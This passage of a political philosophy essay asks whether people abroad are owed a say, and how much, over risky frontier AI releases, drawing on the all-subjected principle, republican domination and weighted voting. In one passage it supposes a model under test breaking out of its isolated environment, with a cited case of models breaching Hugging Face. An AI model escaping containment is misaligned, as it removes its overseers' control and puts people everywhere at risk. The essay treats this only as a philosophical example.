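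Andrić thinks that including only people whom a state normally binds or coerces wouldn't fix this either. If Bureaucracia imposed its traffic laws on Lazyland uninvited and sent its police to enforce them, the Lazylanders would deserve a say over those laws even if Bureaucracia otherwise left them alone.

The principle might work better if it included only people who haven't agreed to their subjection. That would leave the Lazylanders out when they copy the law and include them when Bureaucracia forces it on them. But someone who moves to Sweden also agrees, in a sense, to live under Swedish law, and she should presumably get a vote there eventually. Andrić still defends the principle in the volume that Bowman edited, but on different grounds, arguing from the conceptual link between democracy and self-government.

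His example suggests that a small country that chose to copy California's AI rules wouldn't gain a vote on them by doing so. But it doesn't count against the claim of the woman in Nairobi, because her country hasn't chosen the risk she faces.

### Laws that reach foreigners abroad

The all-subjected principle can also give people a say over another country's laws, because some laws apply to people abroad. Traditionally, any state's courts could try a pirate. Goodin and Arrhenius also cite the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which they read as forbidding anyone anywhere in the world to give material support to terrorists. If Sweden made it a crime for anyone on earth to run an online betting site, everyone on earth would be subject to that law and, on this principle, should have a vote on it, even if Sweden was unlikely ever to prosecute an Australian. The same reasoning applies to AI law, since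 the European Union's AI Act binds foreign companies that sell their models in Europe.

This looks like the worldwide electorate that supporters of the principle hoped to avoid. Andrić thinks the result is correct, because a state that claims to govern foreigners should give them a say, and it can avoid this obligation by no longer making laws for them. A state can't avoid it that way under the all-affected principle, at least in Goodin's version, because people abroad are affected by the laws a state could have passed as well as by those it did.

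This way out is troubling when the danger comes from something a state permits. Suppose American law made it a crime for anyone in the world to break into an AI company's computers, but did not limit the danger the company could impose on people abroad. The woman in Nairobi would be subject to the computer crime law and could claim a say over it. But she could claim no say over whether to pass a law protecting her from the company, if that law bound only American developers. And if Congress narrowed the computer crime law to people in the United States, she would lose even the claim she had. A government could avoid every foreign claim in this way, however dangerous the work it allowed.

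### Combining the two principles

Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, with being bound by a law as one way of being affected, perhaps an especially important one. They argue that the all-subjected principle has to be supplemented by the all-affected principle in any case, for decisions such as going to war. On this proposal, the woman in Nairobi could claim a say even though no American AI law binds her, if the release of a model affects her in some other way. A serious enough chance of death would be enough.

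This proposal is unlikely to persuade people who chose the all-subjected principle because they think receiving orders is different from suffering harm. They can say that a person who is merely harmed may have a claim to protection or compensation, while a person who must obey has a claim to help make the rules. The proposal also faces the same doubts as the all-affected principle. If Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen are right that nobody has explained why being affected should entitle anyone to a say, then calling subjection a kind of affectedness won't explain it either.

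If the two principles stay separate, the legal, authority and coercion accounts give a foreigner whom no AI law binds no say over a model's release. She may still have a right not to be endangered, since such a right needn't depend on having a vote. To base a democratic claim on the all-subjected principle, she would have to show that exposing her to the danger itself subjects her to power, even though nobody has given her an order.

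## Whether exposure to a foreign-made risk is a form of subjection

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some of the physicists were not quite sure that the explosion would leave the atmosphere intact. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them investigated whether it could start a chain reaction that would end life on earth. They thought this very unlikely, but their report, dated the following year, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". If they had been wrong, the test would have killed everyone in Kenya, even though the United States had given no orders to anyone there.

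A state that lets a company train or release a dangerous model permits a project on its own soil that could kill people abroad. Because the state doesn't command those people to do anything, the usual accounts of subjection don't count them as subject to it.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, writes that many philosophers accept a right that others not subject us to a risk of harm, though attempts to spell this right out run into "notorious puzzles". This use of "subject" is little evidence that exposure to risk is a form of subjection. Subjecting a stranger to a risk may only mean endangering her, which doesn't show that whoever endangers her also has power over her.

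### Power at will and with impunity

The best-developed argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as having no master. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants but could interfere at any moment. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this power makes the slave unfree even if the master will probably never use it. Republicans call the slave's condition domination, which means that someone else has a power to interfere with you that you don't control.

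In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply this idea to risk. One of their main cases is Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. A car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife added that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the test.

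The tests did not injure this family, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company still wronged them because it had dominating power over their safety. Power is dominating if its holder can use it at will, without independent justification, and with impunity, without facing a serious penalty or having to justify himself. Both conditions seem to have held in Chandler. Companies had moved their tests from states like California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

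The same reasoning can apply to foreigners. Someone who can interfere with your choices at will and with impunity dominates you. Imposing a serious risk on someone interferes with their choices because it replaces a safe option with a dangerous one, as when the boy's father could no longer walk safely around his neighbourhood. An AI company and the government that permits its work can do this to the woman in Nairobi, and she has no control over whether they do. So they dominate her, even if the model turns out to be harmless. To conclude that she should have a say, we also need the premise that people should share control over the power others hold over them. Most supporters of the all-subjected principle already accept a similar premise about law.

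A simpler explanation would be that risks take away people's safe options, without any appeal to power. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, and he relies on Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, as Abizadeh did for borders. Maheshwari and Nyholm think he is partly right but hasn't explained what is wrong with the power itself. You might catch a virus because you were careless, or because your boss, who alone decides whether you get protection, didn't bother to provide it. The danger could be identical, but your safety depends on your boss's will only in the second case.

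Maheshwari and Nyholm describe dominating power both as power whose holder answers to nobody and, following Pettit, as power that the people under it don't control. These descriptions usually fit the same cases, but they could give different results for AI because the American government can hold up a release. A strict American regulator would make the company answer to somebody, which on the first description might end its domination of people everywhere. On Pettit's description, the regulator would help Americans, who can vote out the politicians behind it, but the woman in Nairobi would depend on Congress as well as on the company. She would be safer, but only in the way that a slave is safer when a kind master replaces a cruel one. Pettit's description fits the slave's case better, and under it the woman has a complaint that good American regulation can't fully resolve.

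### Power over strangers

A critic can reply that a hazard can endanger people without ruling them, as an earthquake does, and that a risky model is perhaps more like an earthquake than a law.

Suppose a general controls a dam above a village in the next country. He has never met the villagers and wants nothing from them, but he can open the sluices whenever he likes. Although he gives them no orders, he still seems to have power over them, and the dam seems to threaten them in a way that heavy rain does not. Beckman could accept this and still deny that democracy is about this kind of power, since the general makes no rules for the villagers to follow. Whether that is a good reply depends on why rules need democratic control. If they need it because nobody should live at another person's mercy, the same reason applies to the dam.

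A better objection is that domination usually involves power over particular people. A master can send his slave to fetch water, and the slave learns to flatter him and guess his moods. Maheshwari and Nyholm think people who live with dominating risks often have to do something similar, such as keeping quiet at work for fear of losing their jobs. The woman in Nairobi does none of this. Nobody at the company knows she exists, and the company can't use the danger to get anything out of her. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican ideas to a much closer relationship, the one between people and the advertising and social media algorithms they deal with regularly.

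Maheshwari and Nyholm don't require a continuing relationship. They say a terrorist can dominate a group by exposing it to the risk of death only once, and the company in Chandler hadn't picked out that family either. But they allow that a single imposition may be too slight to count as domination and may only leave people vulnerable to it later, and they often write of "domination-like effects" instead.

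Frontier AI fits their account better than a single test would, because companies keep releasing models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because extinction would be more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (35, if the risk were exactly 2% each time).

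Sean Gray's theory of democratic inclusion gives this kind of standing power a central place. As Fung and Gray summarize it, whether a decision is undemocratic depends on the relationship that made it possible, so people's influence should track power rather than decisions or their effects. If a company decides to hold a model back, the woman in Nairobi still has a complaint on Gray's view, because the company could reverse its decision next month without asking her. Gray also wants people to be able to resist usurpation, in which others displace their judgment. If the company's managers think a 2% risk is worth taking and she would accept no more than one in a million, they have replaced her judgment with their own on a matter of her own life and death.

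Power has to mean more than having effects on people, or the argument becomes circular. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) uses the concept of domination to examine whether someone's decisions about an AI system negatively affect another person who has no say in them. That is useful for reviewing a system, but if domination meant only this, calling the woman dominated would just repeat that the decision affects her and that she has no say, without explaining why she should have one. The republican argument works only if depending on another person's will is bad for some further reason.

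The company's managers have power over the woman in Nairobi even though they would die along with everyone else. Sharing the danger gives them a reason to be careful, just as affection might give a master a reason to be kind, but it doesn't take away their power. Maheshwari and Nyholm conclude that two drunk drivers who endanger each other also dominate each other, but the woman in Nairobi can't endanger the company in return.

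### The law that protects the laboratory

Arizona let the companies run their tests, and protesters in Chandler who tried to stop them by force risked prison under state law. This suggests another argument for subjection, based on the state's coercion rather than the company's power. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, thinks people abroad don't normally seem to be exposed to another state's coercion, but the protection of a dangerous project may be an exception.

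A state's permission to build a model would mean little if anyone could walk in and switch off the computers, so the state backs it with property law, police, and ultimately an army. The threat of force is meant to prevent acts like the fictional country's invasion of Texas in the name of "climate peacekeeping". If Abizadeh is right that a threat coerces even people who never intend to defy it, then the United States coerces the woman in Nairobi into leaving the project alone. On this argument, it must give her a say in whether the project goes ahead.

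But the laws and police that protect the laboratory also protect a bakery in San Francisco, and nobody thinks that Kenyans should vote on the bakery's opening hours. The laboratory differs because it endangers Kenyans. So the argument from coercion seems to need the all-affected principle to pick out which protected projects matter, in which case coercion itself adds little.

A defender might appeal to self-defence instead. People may normally protect themselves, within limits, from those who endanger them. States require their residents to give up most of that freedom, but offer them police, courts and a vote in exchange. A citizen in Chandler could vote for a governor who would stop the tests. The woman in Nairobi also has to leave the laboratory alone, but she gets much less in return. This explains why the laboratory differs from the bakery, which doesn't endanger anyone.

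It doesn't follow that she should be free to attack the laboratory, since a small chance of death wouldn't justify violence against the people who work there, and a world in which anyone could raid AI companies would be more dangerous for her too. Her complaint is that the state has forbidden self-help without giving her another way to object. An effective right to bring her case before a court or regulator would largely resolve that complaint, so the argument supports legal standing at least as well as it supports a vote. Andrić allows that other ideals might justify a law that binds everyone in the world without giving everyone a say. A law against breaking into AI laboratories looks like a good candidate, because it helps protect foreigners too.

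### A danger that nobody can leave

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström writes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The passengers could also get out of the taxi, whereas people who object to a worldwide risk cannot escape it by leaving.

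Maheshwari and Nyholm treat how hard it is to leave as one measure of domination. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to some danger, but the pupil can usually find another coach. A cleaner who would lose her job by refusing to enter an infected office is much more dependent on her employer. A family in Chandler could have moved away with some difficulty, but a Kenyan can't escape a worldwide danger by emigrating. If being unable to leave helps explain why residents are subject to their state, the Kenyan seems even more subject to whoever controls this danger.

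An asteroid would be as hard to escape as a foreign-made AI risk, but it wouldn't subject people to anyone's power. Being unable to escape a power makes it worse to live under, but doesn't show that the power exists. Inescapability isn't necessary for a democratic claim either, since Swedes can emigrate and should still have a vote in Sweden. It is more useful as support for the domination argument, because it rules out the reply that people who dislike the risk can avoid it.

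It also rules out treating people's failure to leave as consent. Häggström considers asking for each person's informed consent, as doctors do, but notes that this would let anyone stop a project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Elections take place within countries, so an American election of this kind could at most supply the consent of Americans, leaving out most of the eight billion people in his example.

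### Release, loss of control and theft

A deliberate release is the easiest case for the domination argument. The company knows the risk and goes ahead, like the general who opens the sluices because it suits him. The state also backs the decision with coercion, since its law protects both the release and the computers that run the model afterwards.

Suppose that a model under test breaks out of its isolated environment, as OpenAI's models did before they breached Hugging Face, but with catastrophic results. Nobody intended this, just as nobody would have intended the flood if the dam had burst because the general neglected the repairs. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that people can exercise dominating power negligently or recklessly as well as on purpose, and they describe the danger in Chandler as a failure of the company's duty of care. Even a company that took every reasonable precaution would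 have decided how much risk everyone else should run, and it would have done so when it chose to run the test. Once the model escaped, the company could no longer decide what happened. If the people at risk had a say only over public releases, it would therefore come too late.

The argument from coercion likewise applies only before the model escapes. While the model is in the laboratory, the law keeps outsiders from interfering with it. Once it has escaped, the American authorities would presumably welcome help shutting it down.

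Theft is a harder case for both arguments. Suppose a criminal group steals a trained model's files and uses them to design a biological weapon. The thieves now have dominating power over their potential victims, which the company and the state were trying to keep from them. The law barring outsiders from the computers was protecting the woman in Nairobi, so she can hardly object that its coercion left her exposed.

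She may still have a complaint against the company. In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them, without warning, into rooms that people with coronavirus had used. The contractors hadn't created the virus, but Maheshwari and Nyholm still count this as domination because the contractors controlled the cleaners' exposure to it. An AI company also decides whether to build a model that would be dangerous if stolen, and how well to guard it. The comparison is imperfect because the harm from a stolen model also depends on what the thieves choose to do. A say over how the company stores its models could help the woman in Nairobi, but a say over releases would give her no control over the thieves.

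Her exposure is serious because she can't escape the danger in any of these cases, whoever causes it. But that doesn't show whose power she is under.

### Drivers, polluters and the remedy for domination

If a state dominates foreigners by letting a company endanger them, then many states do so already, because coal plants and nuclear reactors also put people across borders at risk. A critic could say that if risk were enough for subjection, every polluting state would have a worldwide electorate, which is the result many people adopted the all-subjected principle to avoid.

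Maheshwari and Nyholm face a smaller version of this objection, in which someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts passers-by at slight risk without asking them. They reply that this may involve some domination, but that other considerations, such as the benefits of letting people play, often outweigh it. They think the possible benefits didn't outweigh the complaints in Chandler. This reply is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible regardless of its benefits. The reply is also weak for AI, because companies expect enormous benefits from their models and would themselves weigh those benefits against the risk.

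A better reply starts from their point that domination comes in degrees and depends on how well safeguards control the power. Drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and can be liable for injuries, all under laws that pedestrians help to make, so they don't endanger people entirely at will or with impunity. Similarly, a polluting state dominates its neighbours less if it has signed a treaty that they can enforce. Without any such safeguard, it isn't absurd to say that the state dominates them.

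Even if exposure to a foreign-made risk is a form of subjection, the people exposed needn't have a vote in the elections of the country where the risk is made. The remedy for slavery is to abolish the master's power, not to give slaves a vote on how he uses it. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest including people in decisions about the risks they face, letting them contest those decisions, and creating institutions that check the decision-makers, but they leave open what would work in a particular case.

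A vote may not be enough. Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Anna Stilz doubts that being affected is a strong basis for protecting people's most important interests. A minority may not have enough votes to defend itself, and people in a worldwide constituency may lack the information and media they need to use their voice well. The Chandler case supports her doubt about votes. Adult citizens there could vote in Arizona's elections, yet Maheshwari and Nyholm think the people running and approving the tests dominated them.

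But a legal constraint is only a partial remedy if the people who imposed it can remove it whenever they like. If Congress banned the most dangerous training runs, the woman in Nairobi would be safer, but she would still depend on Congress not to repeal the ban. A treaty that her own government had signed and could enforce would protect her more reliably, even if she had no vote on each model. How much control the treaty gave her would depend on her influence over her own government.

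## How much say: influence in proportion to stakes

Even if the woman in Nairobi is owed some say over whether a company releases a dangerous model, she might be owed a smaller or larger say than an engineer in San Francisco. As Lagerspetz points out, if people's rights to take part rest on their interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", so everyone with a stake should have some power and no one else should have any. They measure a person's stake by how the decision affects her flourishing, not just her money. Feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to give her more power over it.

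Equal votes are then the special case in which everyone has about the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this is roughly true of a country's citizens in a general election, so they accept one person, one vote there. They would leave a purely local decision to local people. They point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, with citizens' votes counting for one and everyone else's for zero. So anyone who wants to leave frontier AI to American voters already accepts unequal weights, and needs a reason for giving the woman in Nairobi a weight of zero. Brighouse and Fleurbaey believe that so many problems now have worldwide effects that their principle "cries out for the establishment of some kind of world government".

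### Why power should follow stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal votes, often defended as a way of showing everyone equal respect, do so only when stakes are about equal. If a decision could ruin one person's life and would barely affect her neighbours, giving them all the same vote leaves her at the mercy of people with little reason to care. They also appeal to autonomy. If the whole population had an equal vote on where each person lived, everyone would have the same small amount of control over her own life.

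Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass, and each person gets the result that matters most to her.

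Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that weighted votes can pick out the best result. Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option x. In a vote between x and y, they give her vote a weight of |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone badly off. The votes for x then add up to what its supporters would gain, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents would lose, so x wins exactly when the total gains, measured by f, exceed the total losses. Weighted voting also avoids the cycles possible under ordinary majority voting, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because each winner has a higher total of f(I) across everyone than the option it beat.

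The proof assumes that people vote for whichever option is better for them. It also assumes that someone can measure how much each person has at stake. A critic could object that anyone able to measure this would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option is better for them.

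Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes does not give experts extra votes. John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have several votes each because he thought they would judge better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. An AI researcher may influence far more votes than a farmer does, but she should have to do it by giving the farmer good reasons.

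### Does everyone have the same stake in extinction?

Extinction would kill everyone, but people would not have equal stakes in preventing it if what matters is the years of life they would lose. A student of 20 may have sixty years left and a man of 80 only ten, so a 1% chance of extinction shortens her expected life by about seven months and his by about five weeks. By that measure, she should have six votes to his one. Kenya's population is much younger than America's, so the average Kenyan would probably have a weightier vote than the average American.

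Children have the most years to lose and can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think trustees should represent people who can't represent themselves, again in proportion to their stakes. On the main political questions, they would spread the children's share of the vote over the whole electorate instead of giving it to parents. In a worldwide vote, this would leave the balance between adults unchanged. If each country's adults instead held the share of that country's children, countries with many children would gain influence.

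The natural reply to the objection about age is that the old man would lose everything he has, just as the student would. This isn't completely convincing. If a firefighter could save only one of them, many people would want it to be the student, partly because she has more life ahead of her. But hardly anyone thinks murdering an old man is a lesser crime than murdering a young woman. A say over extinction risk seems more like protection against murder than priority for rescue, because it concerns what other people may do to you. Counting years also leaves out much of what extinction would take from people, such as their grandchildren's lives and whatever they hoped to leave behind.

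A model that could cause extinction could probably cause smaller disasters too, and these would harm some people more than others. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament and Danes had hardly any influence, though he thinks Danes would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. With an engineered disease, how badly people were harmed might depend more on the quality of their hospitals than on their distance from the outbreak.

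Suppose, to use invented figures, that a release carries a 5% chance of an epidemic that would kill one person in 50 in poor countries and one in 500 in rich ones. For someone with forty years left to live, that is an average loss of 0.04 years in a poor country and 0.004 in a rich one. If the release also carries a 1% chance of extinction, both people lose another 0.4 years on average, and their total losses are nearly equal. But if the chance of extinction is only one in ten thousand, it adds 0.004 years to each loss, and the total is more than five times as large for the person in the poor country. So people in rich and poor countries face roughly equal danger only if most of it comes from the risk of extinction.

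### A worked example

People also differ in what they would gain from a model. Suppose a company wants to release one in its home country of 0.34 billion people, while 7.86 billion live elsewhere. All the numbers here are invented. Everyone has forty years left to live, and release carries a 1% chance of extinction, so it takes an average of 0.4 years from each person's life. It also brings medicines and higher incomes, worth one extra year of life to each resident of the home country and a tenth of a year to everyone else.

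On balance, each resident gains 0.6 years from release and each outsider loses 0.3. The benefits arrive only if humanity survives, but accounting for this hardly changes the figures. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, a resident's vote should therefore weigh twice as much as an outsider's. Because there are so many more outsiders, residents would still have only about 8% of the total weight, compared with about 4% under equal votes.

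If everyone voted in their own interest, the release would lose heavily under either system, but it would pass unanimously if only the home country voted. That country's residents would gain about 0.2 billion years of life in total, while everyone else would lose about 2.4 billion.

The weights change if we measure a person's stake as Tännsjö suggests, by the largest difference between her possible outcomes. The worst outcome is extinction, which leaves everyone with no years. The best is a safe release, which is worth 41 years to a resident and 40.1 to an outsider, so their stakes are almost equal.

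| How to weigh votes | Weight of each resident | Weight of each outsider | Residents' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | about 4% |
| By average gain or loss | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 8% |
| By best outcome minus worst | 41 | 40.1 | about 4% |

Even when we agree on all the facts, whether people have equal stakes in a release depends on how we measure stakes. One measure, the range from a person's best possible outcome to their worst, ignores probability, which makes it a poor test of who is affected. Arrhenius says that if we take probabilities into account, we should adjust people's influence to match. But ignoring probability matters less when we are dividing power among people who all face the same chance of death.

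Measuring stakes by average gain or loss can also deny a vote to someone whose life is at risk. Suppose the model's benefits are worth exactly 0.4 years to a woman in a third country. They cancel out the danger, so her stake is zero and she gets no vote on a 1% chance of her own death. She has no reason to mind either way only if she would trade danger for benefits at the rate used in the calculation, and she may think that no medicine is worth a 1% chance of killing everyone. She wanted a say in how much danger the benefits justify, but whoever set the weights has already decided that for her.

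Adding the danger to the benefits, instead of subtracting one from the other, would give her a vote. Each resident of the home country would then have nearly three times the weight of an outsider, because a resident would have 1.4 years at stake and an outsider 0.5.

The example also weakens Brighouse and Fleurbaey's answer to the objection that measuring stakes makes voting unnecessary. Calculating the figures of 0.6 and 0.3 requires working out that release is good for residents and bad for outsiders, so whoever measures the size of a person's stake also learns which side she should be on.

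### Christiano's condition

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues against global democracy on the grounds that people's stakes are unequal, as Lefkowitz (2016) explains in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. *Global Democracy* (2019), an Oxford University Press case study in political theory, sets out the underlying condition that democracy treats people as equals only if they have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues it decides.

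The condition applies to all the issues taken together because differences on single issues can even out. One citizen may care more about schools and another about roads, but their state shapes nearly all the fundamental interests of both. International institutions cover fewer issues and affect people much more unevenly. In the case study's main example, world trade accounts for 10 to 15% of some economies and 60 to 70% of others. If everyone had an equal vote on trade rules, people who hardly depended on trade could outvote people whose livelihoods depended on it.

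In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) agrees with Brighouse and Fleurbaey that "power ought to be proportionate to stakes". He thinks states' stakes in international decisions differ so much that the usual methods of equal voting seem inappropriate. He prefers negotiated agreements between states, and thinks fair negotiation would give states equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to their populations and major stakes. He also has doubts about global institutions that don't depend on unequal stakes.

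A worldwide body that dealt only with extinction risk would have no other issues to even out differences in people's stakes, so it would meet Christiano's condition only if their stakes in that risk were roughly equal. Lefkowitz thinks climate policy may be one of the few subjects in which people do have roughly equal stakes. Valentini had argued that people in Bangladesh have more at stake in it than people in Britain and should have more say. Lefkowitz replies that this is probably true only in the short term, and that a greater interest in a strict limit on warming is different from a greater interest in what the limit should be.

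That distinction helps only if a limit that was wrong for Britain would hurt British people as much as a limit that was wrong for Bangladesh would hurt Bangladeshis. This seems doubtful. Extinction fits Lefkowitz's description better than climate change does, because neither wealth nor geography would protect anyone.

But a body that blocks a release to reduce extinction risk also blocks the medicines and income the release would bring. In the worked example, those benefits are worth ten times as much to a resident of the home country as to an outsider. After subtracting the danger, the resident still has twice as much at stake. The case study gives no figure for "roughly equal", but a twofold difference is well below the four- to sevenfold difference in its trade example. It is also smaller than the difference in remaining years between the student and the old man, who have equal votes in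 national elections. So a body limited to extinction risk would plausibly meet the condition. It would be less likely to do so if it also handled copyright or the use of AI in hospitals, where stakes vary much more from country to country.

### Who would measure the stakes?

Someone has to set the weights before a weighted vote, and in the worked example they depend heavily on the estimated risk. If officials put the chance of extinction at 0.25% instead of 1%, each person's expected loss is 0.1 years, which exactly cancels the benefit to outsiders. Their stake falls to zero, so the home country's residents hold all the voting power. A company that wanted its release to pass would have a strong reason to argue for an estimate close to 0.25%.

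Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on different beliefs about the facts if those beliefs are reasonably well informed. This is a good answer to disagreement among voters, but officials must choose one estimate to set the weights. If they used the range from best to worst outcome, the choice of estimate wouldn't matter, because the possible outcomes are the same under every estimate.

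Every group would also have an incentive to exaggerate its stakes before the weights are fixed. The home country could inflate the value of the medicines, and other countries could overstate their vulnerability. Once the weights are fixed, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey note, nobody gains by voting against her own preference. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that the necessary data might be very hard to collect, and that collecting it might intrude too far on people's privacy. They don't think this refutes them, because they are defending weighted votes as an ideal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a general guideline under which power rises with stakes, and don't insist on exact proportions.

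Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have suggested a scheme that seems easier to run. Each person would get the same total voting power and divide it as she likes among the decisions that affect her. The woman in Nairobi could use much of hers on AI and little on road building. No official would have to measure her stake, and if she exaggerated it, she would have less power left for other decisions.

Angell and Huseby reject this scheme because it also counts how much power a person's vote gives her over the world. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and starts to visit, so both have an interest in Australian border rules. Albert would get a smaller vote on those rules than Brita only because France is more powerful than Sweden. This seems unfair to Albert, but a similar adjustment looks more reasonable for frontier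 AI. An American already has a vote in the country that regulates many of the leading AI companies, which is some reason to give her a smaller vote in a worldwide decision about their models.

Another worry is that weighted votes would favour the rich, who have more property for a decision to affect. Angell and Huseby answer that having a lot of money at stake isn't the same as having a strong interest. A billionaire may lose a fortune on one of her many investments, while a few poor people stand to lose the place their way of life depends on. They also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. An investor in an AI company may stand to make billions from a release, but she already has far more than she needs to live as she chooses. Her strongest interest is in staying alive, which everybody else shares.

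### Weighted votes and equal status

Some philosophers think unequal votes are wrong even if somebody could measure stakes perfectly, because people with lighter votes would no longer be the equals of people with heavier ones. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny's view that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", and a similar statement by Elizabeth Anderson. It argues that weighted votes needn't create a hierarchy if the weights reflect real differences in stakes.

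Some existing practices support this reply. Fung and Gray mention parent-teacher associations, which are normally open only to a school's own parents and teachers. Their neighbours have no vote and don't seem to feel inferior as a result. They can see that they are excluded because their children go to a different school, where they can expect to have a vote.

Weighted votes on extinction risk would be harder to accept. If votes were weighted by remaining years, the old man's death would officially matter a sixth as much as the student's. If they were weighted by average gain or loss, each resident of the home country in the worked example would get a double vote because the model would make her healthier and richer. People in poor countries could fairly see this as an extra reward for people already better off.

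Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reduce this unfairness by choosing f so that gains and losses counted for more when they fell on poor people. Angell and Huseby object that this builds one disputed view of justice into the voting rules, when people should be able to settle their disagreements about justice by voting. They also claim that it would give a badly off person who is barely affected by a decision a larger stake than a well-off person whose life plans depend on it. Here they seem to misread the formula. Someone whom the decision leaves no better or worse off gets no weight, however poor she is, and a tiny effect on a poor person would outweigh a huge effect on someone else only if f were extreme. But their first objection still holds, because someone has to choose f before anyone votes.

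Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem when they ask whether people with better moral judgment should have more votes. They accept that judgment varies, but think that above a minimum level there is no publicly acceptable way to rank it, and that a low official ranking would seriously hurt people. So they give everyone above that level an equal vote. The same reasoning supports equal votes on extinction risk even if people's stakes aren't exactly equal. In the worked example, equal votes would cut the home country's share of the voting weight from 8% to 4%, a small change compared with the 100% it has when only its citizens vote.

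## Consultation, vote, veto and compensation

Whether votes should be equal matters only if people are owed votes, and being "owed a say" can mean much less or much more than a vote. In *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, Koenig-Archibugi (2016) deliberately leaves open what form people's influence should take. They might vote on a policy, choose representatives beforehand, hold decision-makers to account afterwards, or argue their case in a public forum.

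Suppose again that a company is deciding whether to release a model that has a one in ten thousand chance of causing human extinction. It might owe the woman in Nairobi any of seven things.

| Entitlement | What she can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration | Nothing herself | Estimate how the release would affect her and give that some weight |
| Reasons | Find out why the company decided as it did | Justify the decision in terms she could accept as relevant |
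| Consultation | Give her view before the decision | Ask for her view and take it seriously |
| Contestation | Challenge the decision before someone independent | Defend the decision, and change it if the challenge succeeds |
| Vote | Help to make the decision | Accept the result |
| Veto | Refuse | Stop if she refuses |
| Compensation | Claim payment for harm | Pay |

Consultation, a vote and a veto give affected people increasing power over a decision, roughly in that order. Compensation is different because the company still decides alone and only pays for the results.

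### Consideration, reasons and consultation

A law could require the company to study how a release would affect people abroad before going ahead. Fung and Gray call this a passive form of influence, since the people affected do nothing. It can protect small children, who couldn't use a vote. But the company would decide what the woman's interests are and how much they count. Lagerspetz points out a similar gap in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. Nobody has to actually accept the norm, or even hear about it, so a board could conclude in a closed meeting that it had passed this test.

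Good intentions may do little to make an organization accountable to the people it affects. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung 2013) describes a study in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked leaders of international aid organizations to whom they should be accountable and to whom they actually were. The leaders said that they should answer to the people they served, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members and hardly at all to those people. An AI company likewise answers to its investors and board, whatever its managers think they owe to Kenyans.

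If the company has to give reasons, outsiders can at least check its thinking. Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, sees democracy as "the empowerment of public reason" rather than the expression of a collective will. When people debate policy openly, some considerations emerge that everyone accepts as relevant, even if they disagree about how much each should count. If the company says it wants to overtake a competitor, the woman in Nairobi can reply that this gives her no reason to accept any danger. If it says the model will speed up research on malaria, she has to take that seriously, though she may still think the risk too high. So a duty to give reasons rules out some justifications but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. She also can't judge a claim that the model is safe if the test results are confidential.

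Consultation gives her a chance to speak before the decision. She might tell the company something it didn't know, such as that her local hospital runs on old software that the model could easily break into. Consultation fails if the company has already made up its mind, or if it asks only people who are likely to agree. Even an honest consultation leaves the decision with the company, which could release the model after considering the answers carefully, even if nine in ten of the people it asked opposed the release.

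### Contesting a decision

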